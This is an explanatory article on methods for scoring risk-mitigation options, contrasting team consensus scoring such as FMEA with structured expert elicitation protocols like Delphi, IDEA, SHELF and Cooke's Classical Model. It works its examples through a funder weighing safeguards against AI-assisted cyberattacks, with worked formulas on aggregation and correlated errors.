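# Consensus Scoring and Independent Expert Elicitation for Risk-Mitigation Options

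## What it means to score risk-mitigation options

A risk-mitigation option is an action that might lower the probability or severity of a stated harm, such as a second check on a drug dose, a flood barrier, or a filter on an AI model's output. Scoring such options means giving each one numbers so that people can compare them and choose. The numbers sometimes come from trials or accident records, but often no such data exist and people have to rely on judgement. In consensus scoring, one team discusses each item and records a single agreed number. In independent elicitation, each expert gives a judgement before learning what the others think, and a stated procedure then combines the answers.

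Suppose a public funder has money for two of four measures against the use of AI models in cyberattacks: outside testing before a model's release, filters on its outputs, tighter security around its files, and a scheme for reporting incidents. No trial compares them. Such gaps in the evidence are common. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and their effectiveness varies over time and between applications. So the funder asks eight experts for numbers. What those numbers mean depends a good deal on exactly what the funder asks.

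### What a score can express

The usual vocabulary comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options when objectives conflict. In the terms of the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a criterion is a measure of progress towards one objective, such as less harm or quick introduction. A score is the number an option receives on one criterion. A weight states how much that criterion counts beside the others, and a ranking is the order in which the options finish. The standard model adds everything up:

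V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here V is an option's overall value, each v is a score from 0 to 100, and the weights w sum to 1. Suppose the filters score 80 for reducing harm and 30 for quick introduction, while the reporting scheme scores 40 and 100. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 put the filters ahead, 65 to 58. With the same scores, equal weights put the reporting scheme ahead, 70 to 55.

It is easy to choose the wrong weights for criteria. People give "safety" a heavy weight because the word sounds important, even when the best and worst options barely differ on it. The Government Analysis Function therefore recommends swing weighting, in which people compare how much the step from worst to best matters on each criterion.

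The scores are harder to interpret than the weights, because a score on a single criterion can be an estimate of fact, a value judgement or an ordinal rating.

An estimate of fact is a claim about the world, such as that filters would stop 40% of the attacks that now succeed, and it is right or wrong even if nobody finds out which. A value judgement states how much an outcome matters to somebody. In the guide's example of an emergency call service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The 20 extra calls are a matter of fact in both cases, but the points express preferences, which no measurement could refute.

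An ordinal rating assigns an item to one of several described levels, which are ranked but not necessarily evenly spaced. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team scores the ways a process might fail, uses ordinal scales. On a scoring sheet from Mississippi State University, a severity of 2 or 3 means slight customer annoyance, and a 9 or 10 means a failure that affects safety and breaks government regulations. These descriptions do not imply that a 10 is five times as bad as a 2. The sheet's occurrence scale does give failure rates, but they are unevenly spaced. Going from 2 to 3 raises the rate tenfold, from 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 15,000, whereas going from 9 to 10 raises it only from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2.

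Strictly speaking, only the estimate of fact can be right or wrong. An occurrence rating comes close because anyone with good records can convert it back into a failure rate and check it, but a severity rating can't be converted and checked this way.

If two of the funder's experts give the filters a 7 and a 4 for "effectiveness", they may disagree about how many attacks the filters would stop, agree about that but differ over how much it matters, or agree on both but read the words on the scale differently. Evidence could settle the disagreement over facts, and a clearer scale would remove the disagreement over words, but a difference in values needs a decision from whoever has the authority to make one. Neither an average of 5.5 nor an agreed score of 6 would show which kind of disagreement the group had.

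The Government Analysis Function distinguishes between two roles. Subject-matter experts judge how options perform and should keep their preferences out of those judgements. "Decision stakeholders" state preferences and should not supply the performance estimates, though one person may hold both roles. Scoring options directly, with no defined scale, mixes performance with preference, and at worst participants share little understanding of what their scores are based on. Montibeller, a management scientist at Loughborough University, makes the same distinction, listing expert judgement where evidence is missing and eliciting the priorities of policy makers and communities as separate difficulties among those such models face in public policy.

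### One team, one number

Hospitals took FMEA over from engineering, and it shows consensus scoring at its most orderly. The steps, as set out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, begin with the choice of a topic, usually a high-risk process, and of a team from several disciplines. The team draws the process as a flowchart and lists the failures that could occur, with their causes and effects. It then scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, where a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to catch. The product of the three is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000 and puts the failures in order. (Multiplying ordinal ratings is mathematically dubious, but it is what FMEA teams do.)

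The team scores each failure in conversation. Someone reads it out, a member proposes a number, the others object or go along, and the team leader writes down one figure. Whoever speaks first may sway the rest through anchoring, in which a number seen or heard earlier influences a later judgement.

Teams need a rule for when members disagree. The Mississippi State University sheet groups ratings into categories such as "low" and "moderate". If two members' ratings fall in neighbouring categories, the team averages them, so a 2 and a 6 become a 4. If the ratings are further apart, the team can't average them or take a majority vote, and must talk until everyone accepts one figure. Members don't have to fully agree with the figure, as long as they "can live with it". A reader of the results would most want to know about these larger disagreements, but the single agreed figure doesn't show them.

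In practice, scoring is often looser than textbooks prescribe. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (Bry, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applied FMEA to a camera system that tracks a patient's body surface during radiotherapy. Three medical physicists and two radiation therapists mapped the work of two clinics, and the study lists 38 possible failures. Two physicists scored the failures separately, and the team then discussed the discrepancies until it agreed. Nine failures reached the team's cut-off for further work, a risk priority number of 100, and the team drew up remedies for them, such as a second check on manually entered data.

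Because the two physicists scored separately first, the study also gives some indication of spread, meaning how far apart experts' separate judgements of one item are. For the nine top failures, the gap between the physicists' risk priority numbers ran from 0 to 66. The largest gap was for a staff member picking the wrong template of motion tolerances, which had a published figure of 127.5. Scores of 3, 6 and 9 from one physicist and 3, 4 and 8 from the other would produce both the gap and the published figure. Their products would be 162 and 96, and the failure would have missed the cut-off on the second physicist's scores alone. In seven of the eight cases where the products differed, the same physicist's was higher, which looks more like a difference in how the two read the scale than eight separate disagreements about radiotherapy.

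In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team scores failures. To score a remedy, the team must score the failure again as if the remedy were in place, then use the drop in the risk priority number as the remedy's score. This drop is a forecast, usually made by the people who proposed the remedy.

### Separate judgements, and the mixtures

In independent elicitation, each of the funder's eight experts would first answer alone, and a formula such as the median would then combine the answers. If they put the share of attacks that filters would stop at 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 75%, the median is 25%, and the funder can also see that the highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest. Combining answers with a formula is called mathematical aggregation, while behavioural aggregation means that the experts agree on a joint answer through discussion.

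Several established procedures combine private judgement with contact between experts. They differ mainly in what experts have seen before they commit to a number.

| Procedure | What an expert sees, and when | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus scoring | Colleagues' views, and often a proposed number, before committing to any figure | One agreed number |
| Independent elicitation with a formula | Nobody else's answer before giving a judgement | Every answer, and the combined figure |
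| Delphi | No answers in the first round; an anonymous summary before each later round | A statistical summary of the last round |
| IDEA protocol | Others' estimates and reasons, after a private first estimate and before a private second one | Private estimates from both rounds, and the combined figure |
| SHELF | Others' judgements, after a private first judgement and before a facilitated meeting | Private judgements, and one agreed probability distribution |
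| Classical Model | Nobody else's answer; each expert also answers test questions | Every answer, the weights earned on the test questions, and the combined distribution |

Bry and colleagues' team would sit near SHELF in this table, though it agreed on single numbers, whereas a SHELF group agrees on a distribution. Many exercises called consensus include a private stage, and whether anyone keeps the private numbers matters as much as the name.

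### What people mean by consensus

A group can declare consensus in several quite different situations. The people who estimate earthquake danger for American nuclear plants had an expensive lesson in this. In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each ran a large study, with many experts, of how often strong shaking would hit plant sites in the eastern United States. Their average results differed significantly at most sites, and several follow-up studies failed to explain fully why. The institute, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), with Robert Budnitz in the chair. The committee's 1997 guidance on probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), SSHAC's *Recommendations for PSHA*, distinguishes four kinds of consensus. Applied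 to the funder's filters, they look like this:

- **Same value.** Every expert believes that filters would stop 40% of successful attacks.
- **Same distribution.** Every expert is unsure in the same way, with 40% as the likeliest figure and nine chances in ten that the truth lies between 10% and 70%.
- **Fair picture of the panel.** The experts hold different views, but all accept one combined distribution as representing the eight of them.
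- **Fair picture of the community.** All accept one combined distribution as representing what informed specialists at large would think, including those outside the room.

SSHAC aims for agreement on a fair picture of the expert community's range of views, and expects this to be the easiest kind of agreement to reach. Agreement on a single value should be rare where uncertainty is large, and a group that reports it may have talked itself into it. Experts who disagree about earthquakes can still agree on how divided their field is. In the committee's own workshops, experts who had to pick one model of ground motion picked different ones, even after long discussion. When they instead spread weights across all the models, their weights were remarkably similar. These workshops were trial runs of the committee's own method with no comparison group, so they show that such agreement can happen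 but not how often.

Aiming to represent the wider expert community also changes how much weight an outlying opinion gets. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion one-fifth of the total weight. If the whole panel, including that expert, agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, a weight of one-hundredth represents the field more fairly. The argument depends on the panel knowing what absent colleagues think, which is itself a judgement.

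The FMEA score that everyone "can live with" fits none of the four kinds, because members do not have to believe it and a single number cannot show the range of their opinions.

The regulator later changed the goal. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) defines it as the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". Analysts should leave out views they find indefensible instead of giving them a token weight. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a study has met this goal, so confidence depends on how faithfully the team followed the process and on a review panel's endorsement.

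### The claims on each side

Advocates of discussion make four claims. The first is that talking gives people shared definitions. SSHAC warns of "unintentional disagreement", in which experts seem to differ because they use words differently. The second is that people learn from one another. The NRC contrasts its process with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts arrive already knowing the answers. The third is that discussion builds commitment. Some participants in the 1980s earthquake studies felt cut off from the final results, and experts in earlier work complained that the combining of answers was a "black box". The fourth is that discussion is supposed to be quick, since the figure is ready when the meeting ends. That may be true for a small team with a short list, but SSHAC's full procedure takes a series of workshops.

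One reason to collect judgements separately is that people in meetings may copy one another. SSHAC favours interaction among experts, but it warns that an agreed result may owe more to negotiation and strong personalities than to what the experts know, and that a group which dwells on its points of agreement will understate its uncertainty. Anchoring makes this worse, so the NRC advises giving experts early hazard results only as ratios to a base case, without absolute figures they could anchor on. Separate answers also show where experts disagree, and anyone can check the formula that combines them. However, they do not guarantee independent evidence, because the experts may all have read the same papers, and SSHAC calls complete independence virtually impossible.

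Testing any of these claims takes questions with known answers, so that researchers can measure how close each method comes to the truth and how well calibrated the experts are, meaning how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. An expert who gives ranges with 90% confidence is well calibrated if about nine in ten of them contain the true value. If only five in ten do, the expert is overconfident. An agreed score of 6 on a ten-point scale comes with no stated confidence, so nobody can check its calibration. The funder's experts could give ranges instead, but the true effect of the filters may stay unknown for years. Researchers who want an answer sooner use seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. They must then argue that skill on seed questions carries over to the questions that matter.

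## How structured elicitation protocols work

In Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and the Classical Model, each expert answers alone before hearing the others' views. According to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, this guards against groupthink, in which group members stop questioning the view that seems to be prevailing, and against deference to dominant members. The four protocols' later steps differ and guard against different errors.

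Before experts give their estimates, the public funder from the earlier example needs a question whose answer can be checked, at least in principle, because experts may read a word like "effective" in different ways. One such question is: of every 100 cyberattacks that now succeed, how many would the filters stop in their first year? Hanea and colleagues call a protocol structured only if it uses several experts, avoids free-form round-table discussion and keeps to questions of this kind. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend a dry run with one or two specialists, who look for ambiguous wording and estimate how long the questions will take. The panel then practises on a few trial questions, since most experts have never had to put their uncertainty into numbers.

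### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than a committee meeting would produce. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four defining features: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. The panellists never meet. They fill in questionnaires, and the organisers pass information between panellists.

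In the first round of the classical version, panellists list the issues they think matter, without giving any numbers. The organisers merge these lists into a questionnaire to avoid asking questions that the panel finds unbalanced or irrelevant. Most organisers skip this round and start with their own questions.

The panellists then give their estimates in private. Since nobody knows who gave which answer, panellists have to judge each argument on its merits rather than on the status of the person who made it.

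The funder's eight experts gave estimates for the filters from 10 to 75%, with a median of 25%. The organisers would then report back to the panel that median and the quartiles, 17.5% and 50%, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Every answer counts equally in these figures, however talkative the panellist. The organisers may also ask the four experts outside the middle half to explain their estimates, and pass the explanations on without names. Rowe and Wright would ask everybody for reasons, because two people can both estimate 20% for quite different reasons. They also warn that sending numbers alone may bring back the pressure to conform that anonymity was supposed to remove, because panellists would see where the majority stands without being given any reason to agree with it.

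The panellists now answer again. People who have defended a position in public often stick to it, and a second anonymous round lets them change their minds without embarrassment. After the last round, the organisers take the mean or median of the answers, weighting everyone equally, so the panel can produce a result even if its members still disagree.

The organisers should stop when the answers are stable, even if they are still far apart. Suppose the expert at 75% moves to 60% in the second round, the two lowest move up to 20%, and nobody moves in the third. The answers still run from 20 to 60%, but a fourth round would probably add nothing. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force consensus when panellists have solid reasons for their different forecasts. They suggest that three rounds with a set questionnaire are generally enough, partly because people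 drop out after each round.

Other organisers want answers to converge. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a guide for healthcare decisions, describes Delphi as a method in which answers should converge after several rounds. It notes that studies have declared consensus at anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version is closer to Rowe and Wright's view. It does not define consensus, and the organisers fix the number of rounds in advance and combine the final answers mathematically.

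Rowe and Wright recommend a panel of 5 to 20 people with different specialities. Bigger panels bring in more knowledge but cost more to run, and beyond some size extra members stop improving the result.

### Nominal groups and IDEA

Delphi panellists can't question each other. In a related method, the nominal group technique (also called "estimate-talk-estimate"), members write down estimates alone, discuss them face to face, and then write down final estimates alone. The organisers average these final estimates. Discussion makes it easier to clear up what people meant, but it also gives the most eloquent member a chance to sway the others. Keeping the final estimates private guards against this, because members can agree in the meeting and still write down what they think.

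IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, has the same basic structure. It mainly adds a careful way of asking participants how uncertain they are. Ecologists use it often, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran it remotely with 76 people in eight randomly formed groups. The participants forecast 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef and the number of stranded turtles.

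In the first stage each participant studies the question, looks for evidence and answers privately, in the reef study under a code name. When the question is about a quantity, the answer has four parts:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. the best estimate;
4. how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

Experts give their limits first because those who start with a best guess may anchor on it and set the limits too close. The fourth part, in which experts state how sure they are of their limits, is there to reduce overconfidence. When people are asked instead for limits they are 90% sure of, they tend to make the range too narrow. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues showed in 2010 that experts are less overconfident when they choose their own limits and then state how sure they are.

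The price is that the ranges are no longer comparable, because one expert may be 60% sure and another 95%. The organisers therefore convert them all to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. The simplest method is linear. It leaves the best estimate where it is and multiplies the distance to each limit by the target confidence divided by the stated confidence:

new lower limit = best − (best − lowest) × target ÷ stated

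new upper limit = best + (highest − best) × target ÷ stated

Suppose an expert thinks that filters would stop at least 10% and at most 55% of attacks, with a best estimate of 25%, and is 60% sure that the true figure lies in that range. To convert this to a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. The lower distance grows from 15 points to 22.5 and the upper from 30 to 45, so the converted range runs from 2.5% to 70%.

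This formula is approximate. If someone's beliefs follow a bell curve, their 90% range is nearly twice as wide as their 60% range, so multiplying the 60% range by 1.5 understates their uncertainty. The formula can also give impossible values. If the same expert had been only 50% sure, the lower limit would have been −2%, and the organisers would have had to cut it off at zero.

The organisers then show each group its members' ranges, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences. Some differences come from misunderstandings. For example, one of the funder's experts may have assumed that an attacker blocked by a filter gives up, while another assumed that the attacker switches to a different AI model. Other differences come from evidence that only one person has seen, or from reasoning that proves flawed when questioned. Giving first answers privately keeps experts from copying each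 other, but it doesn't reveal these problems.

Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the estimates with a formula, usually weighting them equally. The experts don't have to agree, so they have no need to bargain. The method also works for ratings. In the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants used IDEA to score emerging issues, and the organisers kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

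### SHELF and the rational impartial observer

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF at the University of Sheffield. It also uses private answers and a discussion, but the group finishes with a single probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value is. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) sets out the steps and applies them, with a panel of three specialists, to the planning of a clinical trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease.

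The facilitator first trains the experts on a toy problem. The experts then tell one another about their expertise, the evidence they rely on and any interest they have in the outcome, so that the facilitator knows where bias might come from. This was a sensible precaution here because two of the three specialists had helped write the grant application for the trial.

Next, each expert privately gives a minimum and a maximum, then a median and two quartiles. (The lower quartile is the number that the expert thinks the true value has a one in four chance of falling below.) As in IDEA, experts give the outer limits first to guard against anchoring and overconfidence. Experts who dislike quartiles can instead use the roulette method, in which they spread chips over a row of bins and put more chips in the bins they think more likely.

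Software fits a curve to each expert's figures, and the facilitator shows all the curves to the group. This makes the group less likely to mistake one confident speaker's opinion for the general view. The facilitator also uses the curves to find disagreements, and asks experts whose curves barely overlap to explain why.

After the discussion, the group makes a joint judgement. In the talk *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, O'Hagan (2023) uses quartiles and roulette for the individual judgements and a probability method for the group's. The group might, for instance, agree on the probability that filters would stop more than 40% of attacks. The facilitator fits a curve to the answers, reads some of its implications back to the group, and adjusts the curve if they look wrong.

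The experts' task is to say what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence, so they don't have to agree with one another about the filters. Suppose one expert still thinks that filters would stop about 15% of attacks, and another still thinks about 60%. If the facilitator asked them to agree, one might give way, or they might settle on the midpoint of 37 or 38%, a figure neither believes. An observer who found both cases reasonable would instead spread belief over the whole range from 15 to 60%, with more of it on the side that argued better, and both experts can accept that distribution without changing their minds.

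The idea resembles the "fair picture of the community" that SSHAC aimed for, but the two can differ. The observer's curve describes what is reasonable to believe, so a badly argued view may get little weight even if many specialists hold it.

The observer, though, is imagined by the same experts, who have the same loyalties as before. Soares and colleagues worry that SHELF's joint distributions may still be too narrow. They also treat the observer as a fallback for groups that don't reach consensus on their own, whereas on the SHELF website the observer's judgement is the target of the main procedure. The difference matters in practice because experts who turn to the observer only after trying to agree have already been under pressure to conform.

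### The Classical Model

Roger Cooke's Classical Model guards against a different error, trusting the wrong people. Committees tend to listen to senior and well-known members, but Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict who judges uncertain facts well. Cooke's model tests this ability with seed questions, which experts answer alongside the questions of interest, and weights each expert by their performance on the seed questions. Experts may meet for training and to clear up ambiguities, but they don't see each other's answers.

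The usefulness of the test depends on its seed questions. Hanea and Nane consider predictions from the experts' own field the best kind. For example, if a panel is estimating childhood vaccination rates in 2030, the organisers can ask about figures in an official report due out a month later. Often no such figures exist. For a new pairing of parasite and oyster species, organisers had to use data about other pairings. The funder would be in much the same position and might ask how many malicious messages a company's email filter blocked last year, but an expert could answer that question well and still do badly on the one about AI models.

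For each question the expert gives three figures: a low one, which the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one, which the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares p, and call the shares that actually turn up on the M seed questions s. The gap between them is

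I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

which is zero if they match exactly. The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would show a gap at least this large by bad luck alone. To find it, the analyst looks up 2 × M × I(s, p) in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical table. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

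Calibration alone would reward experts who play safe with very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score*. For one question it is

Inf = f₁ ln(f₁/r₁) + f₂ ln(f₂/r₂) + f₃ ln(f₃/r₃) + f₄ ln(f₄/r₄)

where f stands for the probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and r for the share of the whole scale that each interval takes up. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 has spread belief evenly over it and scores zero. The more tightly the expert concentrates belief, the higher the score. The analyst averages it over the questions.

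An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff, often 0.05:

weight = (calibration × information) ÷ (sum of these products for all experts above the cutoff)

For example, suppose two experts answer ten seed questions whose true values are 20%, 35%, 43%, 45%, 48%, 52%, 55%, 57%, 65% and 80%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose expert A answers 30%, 50% and 70% to every question, while expert B, who is more confident, always answers 40%, 50% and 60%.

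| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| 2 × M × I(s, p) | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

A's ranges contained eight of the ten true values, and B's contained six. B's information score is about twice A's, but A's calibration score is about eight times B's, so A scores higher overall. Calibration usually matters more because calibration scores can differ by factors of a thousand or more, while information scores vary much less.

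If just two of the true values change, from 43 to 38 and from 57 to 62, A's scores stay the same. B's count becomes 3, 2, 2, 3, and B's calibration score falls from 0.10 to 0.0018, even though B's answers haven't changed. B would then get less than half of one per cent of the weight without a cutoff, and none with a cutoff of 0.05.

The standard recommendation was eight to ten seed questions, so few that luck strongly affects experts' calibration scores. Bolger and Rowe, two critics of performance weights, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements (cited in Williams et al.). Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 seed questions if there are up to 35 questions of interest and the workshop lasts a day or more.

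The score also doesn't measure how close a median is to the truth. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical ranges for ten questions, one of whom also gets four medians exactly right. Because the model counts an exact hit as falling below the median, that expert's counts are 1, 6, 2, 1, and the calibration score is 0.39, against 0.83 for the other. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, point out that an expert who got nine of ten medians exactly right could fail the 0.05 test.

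Hanea and Nane advise reading the score as little more than a pass or a fail, and not making much of the difference between 0.39 and 0.83. But under the weighting formula, these two experts would get about 32% and 68% of the weight if their information scores were equal.

In the "optimised" version of the model, the analyst chooses the cutoff by trying each expert's own calibration score in turn. For each cutoff, the analyst combines the experts who pass and scores the combination on the same test, as a "virtual expert". The analyst keeps the cutoff that gives the virtual expert the highest product of calibration and information. Sometimes only one or two experts are left with any weight. Hanea and Nane defend this by arguing that the remaining experts' answers already contain most of what the others know. Experts with zero weight still help set the scale on which the model measures information,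 unless the scale has natural limits, as percentages do.

Cooke calls the outcome "rational consensus". The experts and organisers commit in advance to a method of combining the answers, then accept whatever number it produces. This is another sense of consensus, and it doesn't require the experts to agree about the filters.

Researchers can also combine parts of different protocols. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues took the second-round answers from the Great Barrier Reef study, converted the ranges to 90% confidence, and used the limits as the Classical Model's low and high figures to calculate performance weights.

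### Time, effort and the record of disagreement

Delphi is the easiest to organise, since nobody has to be in the same place at the same time. Its drawbacks are that each round of replies takes time and some participants drop out along the way. IDEA can also run by email, with the same drawbacks. For the reef study, Hemming and colleagues emailed invitations to 305 people and recruited 76, of whom 58 completed the second round. Experts can answer about 20 questions in a day, according to guidance that Hanea and colleagues cite, though nobody has properly tested the limit.

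SHELF takes more of everyone's time per question because the experts judge each quantity privately, discuss it and then make a joint judgement, preferably face to face. It also depends heavily on the facilitator. Soares and colleagues call for an experienced one, but according to the SHELF website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to do a competent job.

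In the Classical Model, the organisers do much of the work because they have to find seed questions that are relevant, hard and answerable. They need specialists to help, and those specialists can't then sit on the panel, which is a problem in a small field. Workshops last from half a day to three days. With 15 seed questions and 35 questions of interest, 30% of the experts' answers are used to test the experts.

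Protocols differ just as much in what a reader can later learn about disagreement. Delphi organisers hold every panellist's answers from every round. But a report that gives only the final median and quartiles can mislead, because the spread shrinks when experts with unusual views drop out, even though nobody has changed their mind.

IDEA collects two private answers from each expert, so the funder can see whether its most optimistic expert moved from 75% to 40% and ask which argument changed the estimate. SHELF has no second private answer, so the record would not show whether the same expert was persuaded or only went along with the group.

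The Classical Model leaves the most complete record, because a reader can see each expert's test results alongside the answers. Its combined curve can still hide disagreement among the experts. If the cutoff leaves one of the funder's eight experts with all the weight, the combined curve is that expert's own, and an official who sees only the curve won't know what the other seven thought.

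## What averaging gains and what an agreed score leaves out

Whichever protocol the funder uses, it usually bases its decision on one figure for each measure, often an average. Averages tend to be more accurate than individual judgements because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose two experts estimate that filters would stop 20% and 50% of attacks, and the true figure is 30%. Their estimates are off by 10 and 20 points, but the average, 35%, is off by only 5 because one expert guessed too low and the other too high. If the true figure were 10%, both would have guessed too high, and the average would be off by 25 points, no better than the average of their two errors (10 and 40).

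### The error identity

An exact rule links the error of an average to the judgements behind it:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their judgements

The variance measures spread as the average squared distance between each judgement and the mean. For the two experts it is 225, since each is 15 points from the mean of 35%. If the truth is 30%, their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Subtracting the variance leaves 25, the square of the mean's 5-point error. If the truth is 10%, the average squared error is 850, and subtracting the variance leaves 625, the square of the mean's 25-point error.

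Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit the rule to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 work on neural networks. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. The proof splits each expert's error into the expert's difference from the mean and the mean's difference from the truth. Squaring the sum of these two differences and averaging over the experts gives the variance, the squared error of the mean, and a cross term that is zero because differences from a mean cancel out. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, describes the result as a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

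Since a variance is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average of the individuals' squared errors. This would hold even for experts who answered at random. However, *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the mean need not be more accurate than most of the individuals. Suppose five experts say 32%, a sixth says 92%, and the truth is 30%. The mean is 42%, which is off by 12 points, while five of the six experts are off by only 2. The median, 32%, is much closer here, but the median isn't always better. Francis Galton used the median in his study of guesses at the weight of an ox, and the mean turned out to be much closer.

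The gain also depends on the measure of error. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), the average answer beats an answer picked at random under any strictly convex measure (roughly, one that penalises each extra point of error more than the last). Plain distance from the truth penalises every point equally, so under that measure the average can tie with the random pick instead of beating it, as it did when the truth was 10%.

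An alternative to averaging is to find the best expert and ignore the rest. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, compared the expected squared error of a group's average with that of one member picked at random, with odds that may favour the more skilled. They concluded that a weighted average is almost always better, even if the members are biased, unless the organisers can identify the best member with certainty. The Classical Model's performance weights are a compromise between the two approaches.

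### Experts who make the same mistakes

The identity describes a set of answers once the truth is known. To decide beforehand how many experts to ask, the funder needs to know how closely their errors go together. The correlation between two experts' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. If all the experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, n experts are worth

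n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

experts with unrelated errors. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who describe the resulting upper bounds as "remarkably low". At a correlation of 0.5, six experts are worth 6 ÷ 3.5, or 1.7, and twenty are worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or 1.9. No number of experts is ever worth more than 1 ÷ r, which in this case is 2.

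| Correlation of errors | 2 experts | 6 experts | 20 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Averaging has a limit because experts share part of their error, and averaging reduces only the part that is private to each expert. If a single expert's typical error is 20 points (a variance of 400) and half of that variance is shared, averaging six experts divides the private 200 by six but leaves the shared 200 unchanged. The total is about 233, so the typical error is still about 15 points. Averaging twenty experts would reduce it only to about 14.5. If the experts' errors were unrelated, averaging six would reduce it to about 8.

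Experts make the same errors because they rely on the same sources. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's opinion as a weighted sum of cues, such as test results or past prices, plus random noise. Two experts' opinions are more correlated if the cues are correlated with one another, if there are more cues, and if the experts weight them alike. The correlation between the cues matters most. A low correlation between experts isn't always a good sign, because careless judgment adds noise, which also lowers it.

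In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures may exaggerate how much the experts' errors overlap, because good experts' judgements are correlated partly through following the truth. Still, *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017), which analysed every study in a large database at TU Delft, a Dutch university, found that where experts' judgements were correlated, models that took this into account forecast better than those that didn't.

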